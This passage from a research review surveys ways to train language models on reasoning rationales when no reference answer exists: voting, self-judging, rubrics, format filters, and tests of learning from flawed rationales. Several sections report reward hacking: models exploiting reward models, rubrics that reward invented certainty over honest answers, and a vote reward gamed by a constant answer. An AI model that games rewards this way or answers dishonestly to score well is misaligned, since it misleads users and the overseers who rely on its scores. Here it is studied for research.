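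Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tackle the problem of style directly. Their critic reads rationales, so the experts must have written theirs down. If every expert rationale counted as good and every model rationale as bad, the critic would learn to recognise the source. They put both kinds of text on both sides:

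| Examples of good reasoning | Examples of bad reasoning |
|---|---|
| Expert rationales | Expert rationales with deliberate errors |
| Model rationales that reach the expert's answer | Model rationales that reach another answer |

For school mathematics, a program corrupts an expert rationale by changing an arithmetic sign or a number, or by swapping the final answer with an earlier result. For medical and scientific questions, ChatGPT imitates the expert rationale's style to write a plausible argument for each wrong option. The incorrect rationales still read like an expert's, so style no longer shows which answer is correct.

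An experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K separates the effects of the two precautions. When the critic learned only to distinguish expert rationales from the model's, the trained model solved 31% of the problems. Sorting the model's own rationales by their answers raised this to 56%, and adding corrupted expert rationales left it between 56% and 58%.

The corruptions did improve the critic. The correlation between its scores and correct formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11, and it became better at picking the best of several finished solutions. But sorting by answers made a larger difference to training, and because this is an answer filter, it only works when a program can compare the answers.

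Fanconi and colleagues' method beat supervised fine-tuning on the same expert rationales in seven of nine combinations of model and data set. Training with rewards from an automatic check did better than their method in all nine. They didn't test open-ended tasks. One could corrupt the counsellor's reasoning too, but someone would have to know which changes make the advice worse.

### Rationales between the words of ordinary text

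Ordinary text is far more plentiful than expert answers, and its authors also leave out steps. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, have a model pause after every token of a web page and write a short rationale about what might come next. They sample several rationales at each point. The reward for a rationale is

r = log p(next few tokens | text so far, rationale) − the average for that point

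Training makes rationales with a positive reward more probable. A small added network sets how much each prediction relies on the rationale, because a model's first rationales usually make its predictions worse.

One of their pages explains how magnesium nitride forms. Just before the words "formed by heating the metal", the model wrote a rationale that began setting out the reaction, starting with magnesium. Recalling this ingredient made the next step easier to predict. A less impressive rationale helped because it was almost a paraphrase of the words to come. The page had reached "The first of these tends to", the model wrote "in some sense - to be the more difficult", and the page went on to "trickiest for students".

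*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test. The model makes eight attempts to reason about the next token and predict it. Each attempt earns 1 if the prediction matches the text exactly and 0 otherwise. In one example, the word after "Electric force grows with charge" is "size", so a prediction of "and" would earn 0 even though it could sensibly continue the sentence.

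The task can also encourage reasoning about how people write textbooks instead of about the mathematics in them. When a passage about vectors breaks off after "we can go over some", the trained model's reasoning is about whether teaching materials usually continue with "examples" or "steps".

*RLP* returns to probabilities but considers only one next token. A rationale's reward is the gain over a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without a rationale:

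r = log p(next token | text so far, rationale) − log p(next token | text so far)

In the published algorithm, this comparison has no effect on training, although it seems to ensure that only useful rationales are rewarded. The score without a rationale is the same for all the rationales at a given point, so it cancels when the next step subtracts their average reward.

Suppose the log-probability of the next token is −1 after one rationale, −2 after another, and −0.5 with no rationale. Subtracting the no-rationale value gives rewards of −0.5 and −1.5, which average −1. The first rationale's reward is above average, so the model learns to write that rationale more often, even though it predicts the token better without one. In this respect the method is closer to Quiet-STaR than one would expect from its reward formula.

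| Method | What earns a reward | Cost | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet-STaR | Making the next few tokens more probable than other rationales do | A rationale after every token | Mistral 7B: GSM8K from 5.9% to 10.9%, CommonsenseQA from 36.3% to 47.2% |
| Reinforcement Pre-Training | Naming the next token exactly | Eight long rationales for each chosen token | 14-billion-parameter model: MMLU-Pro from 68.9% to 71.1% |
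| RLP | Making the next token more probable | Roughly 35 times the computation of ordinary training on the same text | Qwen3-1.7B: average on mathematics and science tests from 30.3% to 36.0% |

All three require a lot of compute. With 16-token rationales, one pass of Quiet-STaR over a 1,000-token page generates 16,000 tokens of reasoning, and the finished model must still generate rationales whenever it is used. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) aims to remove that later step by training the model in stages until it can predict without written rationales. Dong and colleagues' main run, with 1,000 steps of 256 positions each, generated about two million rationales to predict some 256,000 tokens.

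Generating reasoning before every token would waste most of the effort on easy words. Zelikman and colleagues found that it barely improved the prediction of arbitrary tokens on average, and that the gains were concentrated on difficult ones, such as the name of a theorem. Their benchmark gains were also smaller after training on general web pages (which gave 8.1% accuracy on GSM8K and 42.6% on CommonsenseQA) than after training on mathematical ones. Dong and colleagues used a smaller model to pick out hard tokens in advance, and the RLP experiments used one random token from each document.

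The gains in the table aren't comparable because the starting models differ so much. Dong and colleagues began with a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, and trained it on 4,428 competition problems with solutions rather than ordinary text. The gain was small for a method that uses eight long rationales per token. After training, the model predicted 23.8% of the hardest tokens correctly, compared with 20.4% for the original model without any rationale.

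The evidence for RLP is stronger. Ordinary training on the same text raised the average only to 30.9%, and RLP kept its advantage when ordinary training used 35 times as much text to match its computation. Identical fine-tuning and reinforcement learning afterward narrowed the gap between the two models from 5.2 points to 2.6, so conventional training on reasoning could supply about half of the benefit.

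### What a good prediction certifies

A low perplexity, like any likelihood score, shows only that a rationale helps to predict a text, and the text may be wrong. The web page about magnesium nitride first gives the formula as MgN₂ and later corrects it to Mg₃N₂. A rationale placed just before the first formula would score higher if it led to the mistake than if it worked out the correct formula. Selecting texts carefully reduces this problem, but then the quality of the reasoning depends on whoever chose the texts.

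As with answer-shown rationales, the recovered reasoning may also differ from the author's own. The counsellor may have advised a month's silence because she had met the brother and knew how he reacts to pressure, but a guess that she wanted to avoid an angry reply could make her letter just as probable. Wang and colleagues describe their rationales as human-like, but they tested the trained model's writing and had no record of the original writers' thinking to compare the rationales with.

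The contest certifies even less about the rationale, because Cai and colleagues' critic never reads it.

Training on human text can also reward reasoning that people would rather not reproduce. If a bank rejected applicants from certain districts out of prejudice, a prejudiced rationale would probably best predict the text of its rejection letters. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no safeguard against harmful or biased reasoning that improves the model's predictions. They add that it is unclear what people should use the rationales for, other than improving predictions.

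## What replaces the answer check when there is no reference answer?

Methods that recover reasoning from an expert's answer don't work for the many questions where developers have no answer. The model can still write rationales for these questions, but developers need a way to choose among them. They have tried taking a vote, having the model judge its own work, scoring responses against a rubric, and checking only that the text is well formed.

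### Taking a vote

Voting replaces the reference answer with the model's most common answer:

1. The model answers the question many times.
2. A program extracts the final answers and counts them.
3. The developer keeps the rationales that end in the most common answer and discards the rest.

Like the agreement filter for machine-written questions, this fails if the model usually makes the same mistake.

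Suppose the answer to a question about employment law is "two years", but the model tends to apply a rule for another kind of claim and answer "three years". In 100 attempts, it gives the wrong answer 60 times and the right one 40 times. A majority vote keeps the 60 rationales that end in the wrong answer and discards the 40 that end in the right one. Training on all 100 would have been better, since 40% of them end in the right answer.

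More attempts make this worse, because the vote becomes more likely to settle on the model's favourite answer:

| Attempts | Chance that the wrong answer wins |
|---|---|
| 5 | 68% |
| 15 | 79% |
| 101 | 98% |

Now suppose the 60 wrong attempts split evenly among three answers. Each gets 20 votes, so the right answer wins with 40, and every rationale the developer keeps reaches the right answer. The model is no more accurate than before, but its errors no longer agree. The developer can't tell from the vote counts which case has occurred, and if anything, the wrong answer with 60 votes looks more convincing than the right one with 40.

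Voting can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. If each attempt that matches the majority earns 1 and the others earn 0, the 60 wrong attempts get an advantage of about 0.8 and the 40 correct ones about −1.2. Training then makes the correct answer rarer until every attempt gives the same wrong answer, after which further training on the question changes nothing. The same process helps when the correct answer is the most common one at the start. A model could also earn the full reward by answering "7" to every question.

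In mathematics, data selected by majority vote can work well. OpenMathInstruct-2 filtered its solutions this way. In a comparison by Yuan and colleagues, a model trained on 2.8 million of its examples scored 59.3% on MATH, 3.7 points more than after training on NaturalReasoning. The vote may explain little of the difference, though, because OpenMathInstruct-2 contains only mathematics and a larger model wrote its solutions.

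Yuan and colleagues also tested voting on 15,000 science questions, with mixed results. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 32 responses to each question, and they fine-tuned it on a response that gave the most common answer. Its average score on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro rose by 1.1 points. They then tried preference training, which makes one response more probable and another less probable. When they used the response chosen by voting as the good example and a random response as the bad one, the average fell by 1.1 points. The pairing, rather than the voting, could have caused the drop, because a random response may be as good as the chosen one. They also ran only one round of training, which can't show whether a model would gradually collapse over repeated rounds.

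A vote is no use for the brother's letter, because no two replies will match.

### Having the model judge its own work

A judge doesn't need matching answers. In the simplest version, Yuan and colleagues showed Llama a question and one of its own responses, asked whether the response was valid, and computed

score = log p("yes") − log p("no")

The score is positive if the model leans towards "yes". They trained on the highest-scoring of the 32 responses, and in a stricter version dropped any question whose best response scored below zero. For comparison, they had two much larger reward models make the choice instead. The table gives the average over GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro:

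| What chose the responses | Fine-tuning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40.81 | 40.81 |
| Majority vote | 41.91 | 39.71 |
| Reward model, 70 billion parameters | 41.81 | 43.12 |
| Mathematics reward model, 72 billion parameters | 42.01 | 39.65 |
| Llama's own score | 42.35 | 43.22 |
| Llama's own score, negative scores dropped | 42.54 | 43.67 |

The small model selected its own training examples at least as well as graders about nine times its size. But the gains were modest, at best 3.2 points on GPQA-Diamond, or about six of its 198 questions. Yuan and colleagues also selected the 15,000 training questions for their similarity to other GPQA questions. Kawabata and Sugawara had less success with such scores on yes-or-no questions.

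Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, made self-judging much stricter. They took about 88,000 questions in mathematics, science and programming and ignored the answers that came with them. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each question.
2. It reads a solution without the question, guesses what the question was, and compares its guess with the real one. This should catch solutions that answer something else.
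3. It looks for false facts, calculation errors and faulty logic.
4. It decides whether the solution is completely correct. The prompt tells it to work out a solution of its own for comparison and to reject anything partial.
5. The checks in steps 2 to 4 run five times each. A solution enters the training set only if it passes every time.

A solution therefore needs 15 favourable verdicts. Suppose a sound solution has a 95% chance of getting each one and a faulty solution has a 70% chance. If the verdicts were independent, 46% of sound solutions and 0.5% of faulty ones would pass. But the same model gives all 15 verdicts. If it has learned the wrong rule of employment law, it may approve the answer "three years" every time and reject "two years". The correctness check compares the solution with a reference answer that the model has just written, so it has the same main weakness as a vote.

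On tests with known answers, the method worked well. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 59.3% | 69.3% |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 39.3% | 46.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 50.8% | 60.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 8.5% | 10.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 45.1% | 49.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 37.5% | 41.9% |

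The average gain was 8.4 points in mathematics, 5.6 in science and 4.2 in programming. (The paper's abstract gives figures twice as large because it adds the gains on the two tests in each subject.)

The strict checks seem to matter. In mathematics, training on unfiltered solutions gained 2.4 points on average, while filtering them by asking the model five times whether each was correct gained 4.9. In programming, training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse. A strict filter also needs plenty of solutions to choose from. With one solution per question, repeating each check five times gave a smaller gain in mathematics than repeating it three times.

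Some of the gain in mathematics may be luck. When each check ran three times instead of five, the score on AIME 2026 rose by 1.7 points instead of 10.0, although both versions did about equally well on the four tests that Lee and Liang used to choose their models. Results were also weaker for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, whose score on Humanity's Last Exam fell from 12.3% to 11.4%. A weaker model writes worse solutions and is presumably worse at judging them.

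Generating eight solutions and judging each one 20 times can add up to 168 calls per question, or nearly 15 million for the whole collection. The developer makes these calls only once. When Lee and Liang instead applied the same checks to the original model's answers during the test, that model scored 68.0% on AIME 2026, slightly less than the trained model scored with a single attempt per problem.

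The checks would be less useful for the brother's letter than for these three subjects, which all have right answers. A model could easily confirm that a reply is about a hurtful letter, but it would have few facts to verify. To judge correctness, it would write its own reply. If that reply was a short, warm note, the model might reject the advice to keep silent for a month.

### Marking against a rubric

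A rubric can accept both the reply that suggests a warm note and the one that suggests a month's silence. Both could meet criteria such as acknowledging the hurt, not guessing at the brother's motives and suggesting what to do next.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such criteria into a reward for reinforcement learning. Let wⱼ be the weight of criterion j, and let cⱼ be 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the weighted average

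r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

With a single criterion, "matches the reference answer", this is the ordinary answer check.

One of their questions concerns a man of 65 kg with dangerously acidic blood. How much sodium bicarbonate should he receive in the first four hours? The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of quantity) but recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table shows the rubric in shortened form, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues assigned to each type of criterion in training:

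| Criterion | Type | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the standard formula for the full correction | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation that gives 780 mEq | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the blood values as severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 |
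| Doesn't omit the risks of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 |

A response that did the calculation correctly but then advised giving all 780 mEq at once, five times the recommended dose, could still earn the marks for the formula, the calculation, the patient's data and the interpretation. Those marks add up to 2.7 out of a total weight of 5.3, or 51%. A weighted average can therefore let marks for small things make up for a dangerous mistake.

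Gunjal and colleagues got better results than with the formula by showing the judge the whole rubric and having it give one overall score from 1 to 10. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B this way on about 20,000 medical questions and another on about 20,000 scientific ones. They tested the medical model on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations that a judge marks against physicians' rubrics, and the science model on GPQA-Diamond. The relative gains over training on a judge's score without a rubric were up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond.

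These rubrics don't really do without a reference answer, because GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote them from one. The criterion about 150 mEq comes straight from it. A smaller experiment, with HealthBench conversations for both training and testing, measured how much this matters:

| Source of the reward | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Judge's direct score | 23.9% |
| Judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
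| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Rubrics written by a model that saw only the question therefore gave about two thirds of the improvement. This is the most encouraging result for tasks without reference answers, although HealthBench favours models trained on rubrics because it is marked with rubrics itself. The smaller gain on multiple-choice questions may be a better guide to what the model learned.

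The choice of criteria mattered more than their weights. Rubrics with only the essential criteria gave 34.9%, while complete rubrics gave 37.2% with importance labels and 38.8% without them. Using one generic list of criteria for every question did worse than using question-specific rubrics.

Yes-or-no criteria also produce many ties, and a model learns nothing from attempts with equal rewards. *Rubric-Arrow* (Jiang, Dong et al., 2026) measured how often judges scored the better of two responses higher. They did so 42.1% of the time on average when marking each response separately against a rubric, compared with 64.9% without a rubric. A result below 50% suggests that ties counted as failures. To reduce ties, the paper replaces each verdict with the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". Two responses that both meet a criterion, with probabilities of 95% and 55%,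 then score 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 each.

Which text the judge grades also matters for choosing rationales. Chen and colleagues distinguish rubrics that grade the final response from rubrics that grade the reasoning steps to catch correct answers reached by faulty logic. The bicarbonate rubric covers the working shown in the response. If a model reasons at length before responding and the judge reads only the response, a high mark is no better evidence of sound reasoning than a matching answer is.

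### Rubrics that reward dishonest answers

A criterion can also be wrong. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) presents 169 tasks that each pair a few documents with a question that can't be answered from them. In one, the documents report no trials of ivermectin for preventing COVID-19 infection and only very weak evidence on hospital patients. The task nevertheless requires a single percentage, with no hedging, for the probability that the drug prevents such outcomes. An honest reply would explain that the documents don't support any figure.

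Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric for this task that awarded 15 points for giving a percentage, 15 for expressing no uncertainty and 20 for putting the drug's chance of preventing infection at 0.0%. The model had treated a lack of trials as proof that the drug doesn't work. The answer "0.0%" scored 100 out of 100, while an honest explanation scored 36.

Qin and colleagues tested eleven models as rubric writers with the same procedure:

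1. The model writes a rubric from the question and the documents. The prompt doesn't mention that the question may be unanswerable.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as highly as possible.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 marks that answer and a prepared honest one against the rubric.
4. Opus 5 checks the high-scoring answer against a list of what an honest answer may and may not claim.

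The rubric fails if a dishonest answer scores at least as well as the honest one. On 150 of the tasks, the failure rate ranged from 8% for rubrics written by Opus 5 to 26% for those written by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, it ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on the list of permitted claims never failed on these 45 tasks, so a good rubric was possible in every case.

An instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the failure rate, but not enough. On the 45 difficult tasks, the rate fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for a version of GPT-5.6, and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the three comparisons.

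The failure rates depend heavily on which model does the final check. For one set of 45 rubrics and answers, Opus 5 found 15 failures, Gemini 3.8 Flash found 30 and GPT-5.6 found 34. The range of 8% to 26% could therefore be much too low, unless the other two models were too strict.

The test is also deliberately adversarial. A model in training doesn't normally see the rubric, and most requests have some good answer, so ordinary failure rates should be lower. But reinforcement learning gives a model thousands of attempts to discover what scores well. A developer who used Sonnet's rubric to select training examples would keep the rationale that invents a probability and discard the one that explains why there isn't one.

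### Checking only the form

The easiest substitute is to filter examples by their form and ignore their content. Mistral AI collected rationales for its small Ministral 3 models on mathematics, code, general dialogue, instruction following, tool use and other tasks. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), it applied "lightweight filtering" to remove examples with poor formatting, excessive repetition or unwanted language switches.

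In the train example, a rationale with two cancelling errors would pass such a filter, and so would a tidy one that concludes the train arrives at 18:15. If 40% of the rationales are sound before filtering, about 40% will be sound afterwards, unless the faulty ones are also less tidy. The filter is still useful because a model trained on endless repetition may learn to repeat itself, but filtering doesn't guarantee that the model will avoid this. After ordinary fine-tuning on the filtered examples, the smallest Ministral model was wordy and repetitive and sometimes never stopped writing, so Mistral AI also had to train it to imitate a larger model's token probabilities.

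After the form check, Mistral AI used reinforcement learning as a further control on the models, first on mathematics, code and visual reasoning, and then on general chat and open-ended requests. For the general requests, a model judge applied a rubric, and the reward was the share of criteria met. In the last stage, a reward model compared pairs of responses. Mistral AI removed the rationales before this comparison, so a bad rationale could count against a response only by making the response itself worse.

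NVIDIA used similar checks for some of the training data for Nemotron 3 Ultra, its large open model of 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote proofs for 5,751 mathematical problems and also reviewed proofs. NVIDIA kept the 82,737 samples that followed the required structure and finished within the length limit. For about 18,000 programming problems, it kept solutions that compiled, which shows that the code can run but not that it solves the problem. Most of the examples may well be correct because the teacher model is strong, but neither filter can confirm this.

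### Published practice in 2026

For R1, DeepSeek-AI limited its use of learned preference models because they led to reward hacking. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that, for tasks that are hard to check, the company no longer trains a separate model to turn human preferences into a single score. Instead, it collects prompts with rubrics and uses the model in training as the judge. Reinforcement learning improves the model's judging and its answers together. DeepSeek-AI trains separate specialists for different subjects this way, then merges more than ten of them into the final model by training it to match the specialists' token probabilities on attempts it writes itself.

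This approach is appealing because the judge can reason about a response before marking it and improves along with the writer. But as with other self-judging, a misconception that spoils an answer may also lead the judge to approve it. The only outside check DeepSeek-AI mentions is "a minimal set of diverse human annotations." Its account of post-training omits the number of annotations, who or what wrote the rubrics, and how a verdict is turned into a reward. The company describes the scoring as "highly robust" and the performance as superior, but the account includes no comparison to support either claim.

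NVIDIA also built the judge for Nemotron 3 Ultra's chat training from the model itself, but kept it as a separate copy. It had found that larger models increasingly exploited weaknesses in reward models, especially smaller reward models. Judges that reason before scoring helped, but "substantial failure cases" remained. The new judge compares two responses and scores each, applying written principles if the developer supplies them. After each round of training, NVIDIA tested the chat model for weaknesses and collected new data to address them. This at least gives people a regular chance to notice when the judge is rewarding the wrong thing.

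For its chat fine-tuning examples, NVIDIA started with prompts from public collections of chatbot conversations. The model GLM-5 wrote several responses to each prompt, and a model judge picked the best. A simulated user then continued the conversation by asking for clarification, challenging an assumption or changing the task. Some conversations deliberately included weaker earlier responses so that the student model would learn to recover from them, but the student was trained only on the final response.

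NVIDIA describes how it chose these responses but doesn't mention checking the reasoning behind them or say whether the judge could see it. It gives more detail about its set of questions from science and other academic subjects, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote at least four solutions to each question and a separate model graded every solution for correctness.

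## Do models need correct rationales to become more accurate?

In mathematics, small student models learn nearly as much from faulty rationales as from correct ones, as long as the faulty rationales are competent attempts that went wrong somewhere. The lack of an answer check would then lower their accuracy only slightly. Incoherent rationales do much more harm. In medicine and law, the greatest risk is probably false statements of fact, and these experiments barely test their effect.

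### Training on wrong answers only

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, trained some students only on solutions with wrong answers and others only on solutions with correct ones:

1. They chose 3,000 mathematics problems at random from a larger collection.
2. Qwen3-4B wrote 16 solutions to each problem, 48,000 in all.
3. A program checked the final answers and found 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect.
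4. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each student on the correct solutions and another on the incorrect ones.

The table gives average accuracy in percent. The mathematics figures cover five tests, and the others cover MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

| Student | Mathematics: untrained | Correct | Incorrect | Other subjects: untrained | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
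| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 17.1 | 23.5 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 27.4 | 37.3 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 23.7 | 34.7 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 31.3 |

These results come from ordinary fine-tuning, and a second loss function gave similar ones. On average, students trained on incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the mathematics accuracy of those trained on correct solutions, and improved 94.7% as much. In the table, however, Llama improved only 79% as much. Outside mathematics, accuracy usually differed by about a point, and was sometimes higher with incorrect solutions.

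The pattern held when Gemma 3 12B, a model from another family, wrote the solutions. It was a little weaker when Qwen3-4B wrote much longer rationales in its reasoning mode. In that case, the 4-billion-parameter student scored 46.5% after training on correct solutions and 44.4% after training on incorrect ones.

The two training sets differ in more than correctness. The incorrect set is 16% larger and contains more solutions to hard problems, because it includes nothing from problems that the teacher solved in all 16 attempts. Either difference could offset some of the harm from errors. In another of the team's experiments, though, the choice of problems mattered little. Sampling 128 solutions to each of 500 problems gave about the same results as sampling four solutions to each of 16,000.

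### Habits or facts?

Yu and colleagues argue that students mainly learn habits of reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts and carrying a derivation through to the end. A solution can show these habits and still get the answer wrong. In one of their examples, the problem is to compute the product 8/4 × 12/8 × … × 2008/2004. Each fraction simplifies to (n + 1)/n, and nearly everything cancels, which leaves 502. The faulty solution uses the same idea but starts n at 2 instead of 1 and gets 503/2.

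To see whether students memorised such mistakes, the researchers tested them on the training problems. The 4-billion-parameter student was trained only on wrong answers to these problems, yet its accuracy on them rose from 13.1% to 34.6%. Training on correct answers instead raised it to 36.4%. Students with 8 and 14 billion parameters also improved when they trained only on problems they could already solve at least seven times out of eight.

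Training on science questions supports the same conclusion. Correct science rationales raised the 4-billion-parameter student's average mathematics score from 19.1% to 44.6%, and incorrect ones raised it to 43.7%. Both scores are slightly higher than those after training on mathematics, which suggests that the student was not mainly learning facts.

Much of the improvement came from students more reliably solving problems they could already solve some of the time. Before training, the smallest student solved 6.9% of the problems on an average attempt but 50.5% at least once in 16 attempts. Training on correct solutions raised the first figure to 26.5% but the second only to 57.5%. Three of the four students were base models, which haven't been trained to respond to requests. Part of their gain may come from learning to finish a solution and state an answer in the expected form, which they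 can also learn from wrong solutions.

A developer with few correct examples may benefit from adding incorrect ones. When Yu and colleagues had only 512 correct solutions, adding five incorrect ones for each raised the smallest student model's mathematics average from 20.4% to 26.4%. Adding the incorrect solutions was better than adding nothing, but because it made the training set six times as large, the result doesn't show that an incorrect solution is as useful as a correct one. The benefit shrank as the number of correct solutions grew.

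How useful a rationale is for training depends on how closely it resembles the student model's own writing, as well as on whether it is correct. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on human solutions to MATH problems, and it scored 30%. It scored 37% when trained on the same solutions reworded by a larger Gemma model, and 34% when trained on correct solutions that the larger model wrote itself. Lee and colleagues, who experimented with rationales written by a model that had been shown the answer, also found that correct reasoning can make a poor training example.

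### Slips and incoherent reasoning

A competent rationale can contain a slip, such as starting a count at 2 instead of 1. A rationale can also be incoherent, meaning that its steps don't follow from one another, even if each makes sense by itself. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared these two flaws by damaging good rationales in different ways.

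They started with 4,618 correct mathematics solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each damaged version. For the "wrong final answers" version, they used a similar number of solutions that had ended incorrectly. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests:

| Training rationales | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
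| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| A third of the steps shuffled | 62.3% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final write-up | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Student models trained on shuffled reasoning steps used the phrases of careful reasoning where they served no purpose. More than 92% of their responses opened with an expression such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. A student model trained on steps from other problems would write "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

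Li and colleagues' results support the claim that student models tolerate many local errors in a rationale if the argument remains coherent. Shuffling a third of the steps did about as much harm as replacing 70% of the digits. But the paper's conclusion that structure matters and the content of the steps has minimal impact is too strong, because replacing every digit destroyed the model's ability to do mathematics.

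The harm from wrong final answers is also hard to judge from this experiment. The 3.2-point loss is a third of the 9.6 points that training on correct solutions added. But most of the loss comes from the 2024 AIME, where the student solved nine problems instead of twelve, a difference that could easily be chance.

One reason that errors do little harm may be that models often recover from them. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traces which steps of a rationale contribute to its conclusion. Most errors in the rationales it studied played no part in the final answer. A manual check of these unused errors found that the model had switched to a different strategy in 40% of cases and corrected itself in 33%. Training a student model on such a rationale exposes it to both the error and the recovery. This explanation works best for rationales that contain errors but reach the right answer, since a rationale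 with a wrong answer usually contains at least one error that the model didn't fix.

Coherence isn't always necessary either. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) describes models trained from scratch on formal problems, with a solver's search steps as rationales. Training on rationales unrelated to the problem gave about the same accuracy as training on correct ones. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that in school mathematics, shuffling a tenth of the tokens in part of each training rationale barely lowered accuracy, although none of the rationales the trained model wrote passed verification.

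This seems to contradict the finding that training on steps taken from other problems does harm. A possible explanation is that Li and colleagues' student model could already reason well, and the incoherent examples damaged that ability. A model trained from scratch on a single formal task doesn't yet have that ability, so the examples can't damage it.

### Rationales that are wrong throughout

Chandra and colleagues read ten solutions with wrong answers from Gemma 2 27B and found only minor problems in six. Of ten solutions with correct answers, four were fundamentally flawed. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that training on solutions with wrong answers can look harmless because many of their rationales are mostly sound, and some solutions with correct answers have flawed rationales too.

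The researchers therefore asked the same model to write completely flawed solutions to MATH problems. These contained invented formulas and false theorems, and all ended in wrong answers. The team mixed them with solutions that had correct answers and fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on each mixture:

| Share of completely flawed solutions | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
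| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

Training on ordinary solutions with wrong answers gave 19%. The untrained student scored 12%, and training only on flawed solutions lowered its score. These figures are the best scores from each training run, which probably inflates them all a little, but the decline is too steady to dismiss.

Wrong answers also did more harm on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Three student models solved 34% to 38% of the puzzles after training on correct attempts, but only 16% to 21% after training on incorrect ones. Both sets of attempts followed the rules of the puzzle. Models presumably learn less from incorrect attempts here because the hard part is finding the exact sequence of operations. But on school mathematics, training on incorrect solutions worked as well as training on correct ones.

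### False steps with correct answers

All of these incorrect solutions end in wrong answers, so the experiments can't separate the effect of a false step from the effect of a wrong answer. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) kept every answer correct and changed only the rationale, using questions that come with a passage.

One question asks where else Morus Hasratyan worked while he was at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where the passage says he worked from 1964 to 1975. A true rationale names the relation between the dates ("during") and cites the line about the museum. To make a false one, a program picked the wrong relation and an irrelevant line, such as one about a job that ended in 1960, but the training example still gave the museum as the answer.

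CoTemp has questions about overlapping dates like this one. MARCO contains real search queries, and bAbI contains simple stories. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Student and test | Answers only | True rationales | False rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CoTemp | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MARCO | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, bAbI | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CoTemp | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
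| Llama 3.2 1B, MARCO | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, bAbI | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CoTemp | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |

Bhambri and colleagues argue that these results refute the assumption that true rationales necessarily improve accuracy. The results do refute it, but the answers-only column suggests a simpler interpretation. True rationales rarely helped on these tasks, so the student models would have gained little by relying on rationales. A model that has learned to find the answer directly in the passage loses little accuracy if the rationale before the answer is false.

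The exception is Qwen3-1.7B on MARCO, where both true and false rationales helped a great deal, and true ones beat false ones by 6 points. True rationales also did better with the larger Llama student on CoTemp, although the 2.7-point difference on 950 questions could be partly due to chance.

### Does filtering improve accuracy?

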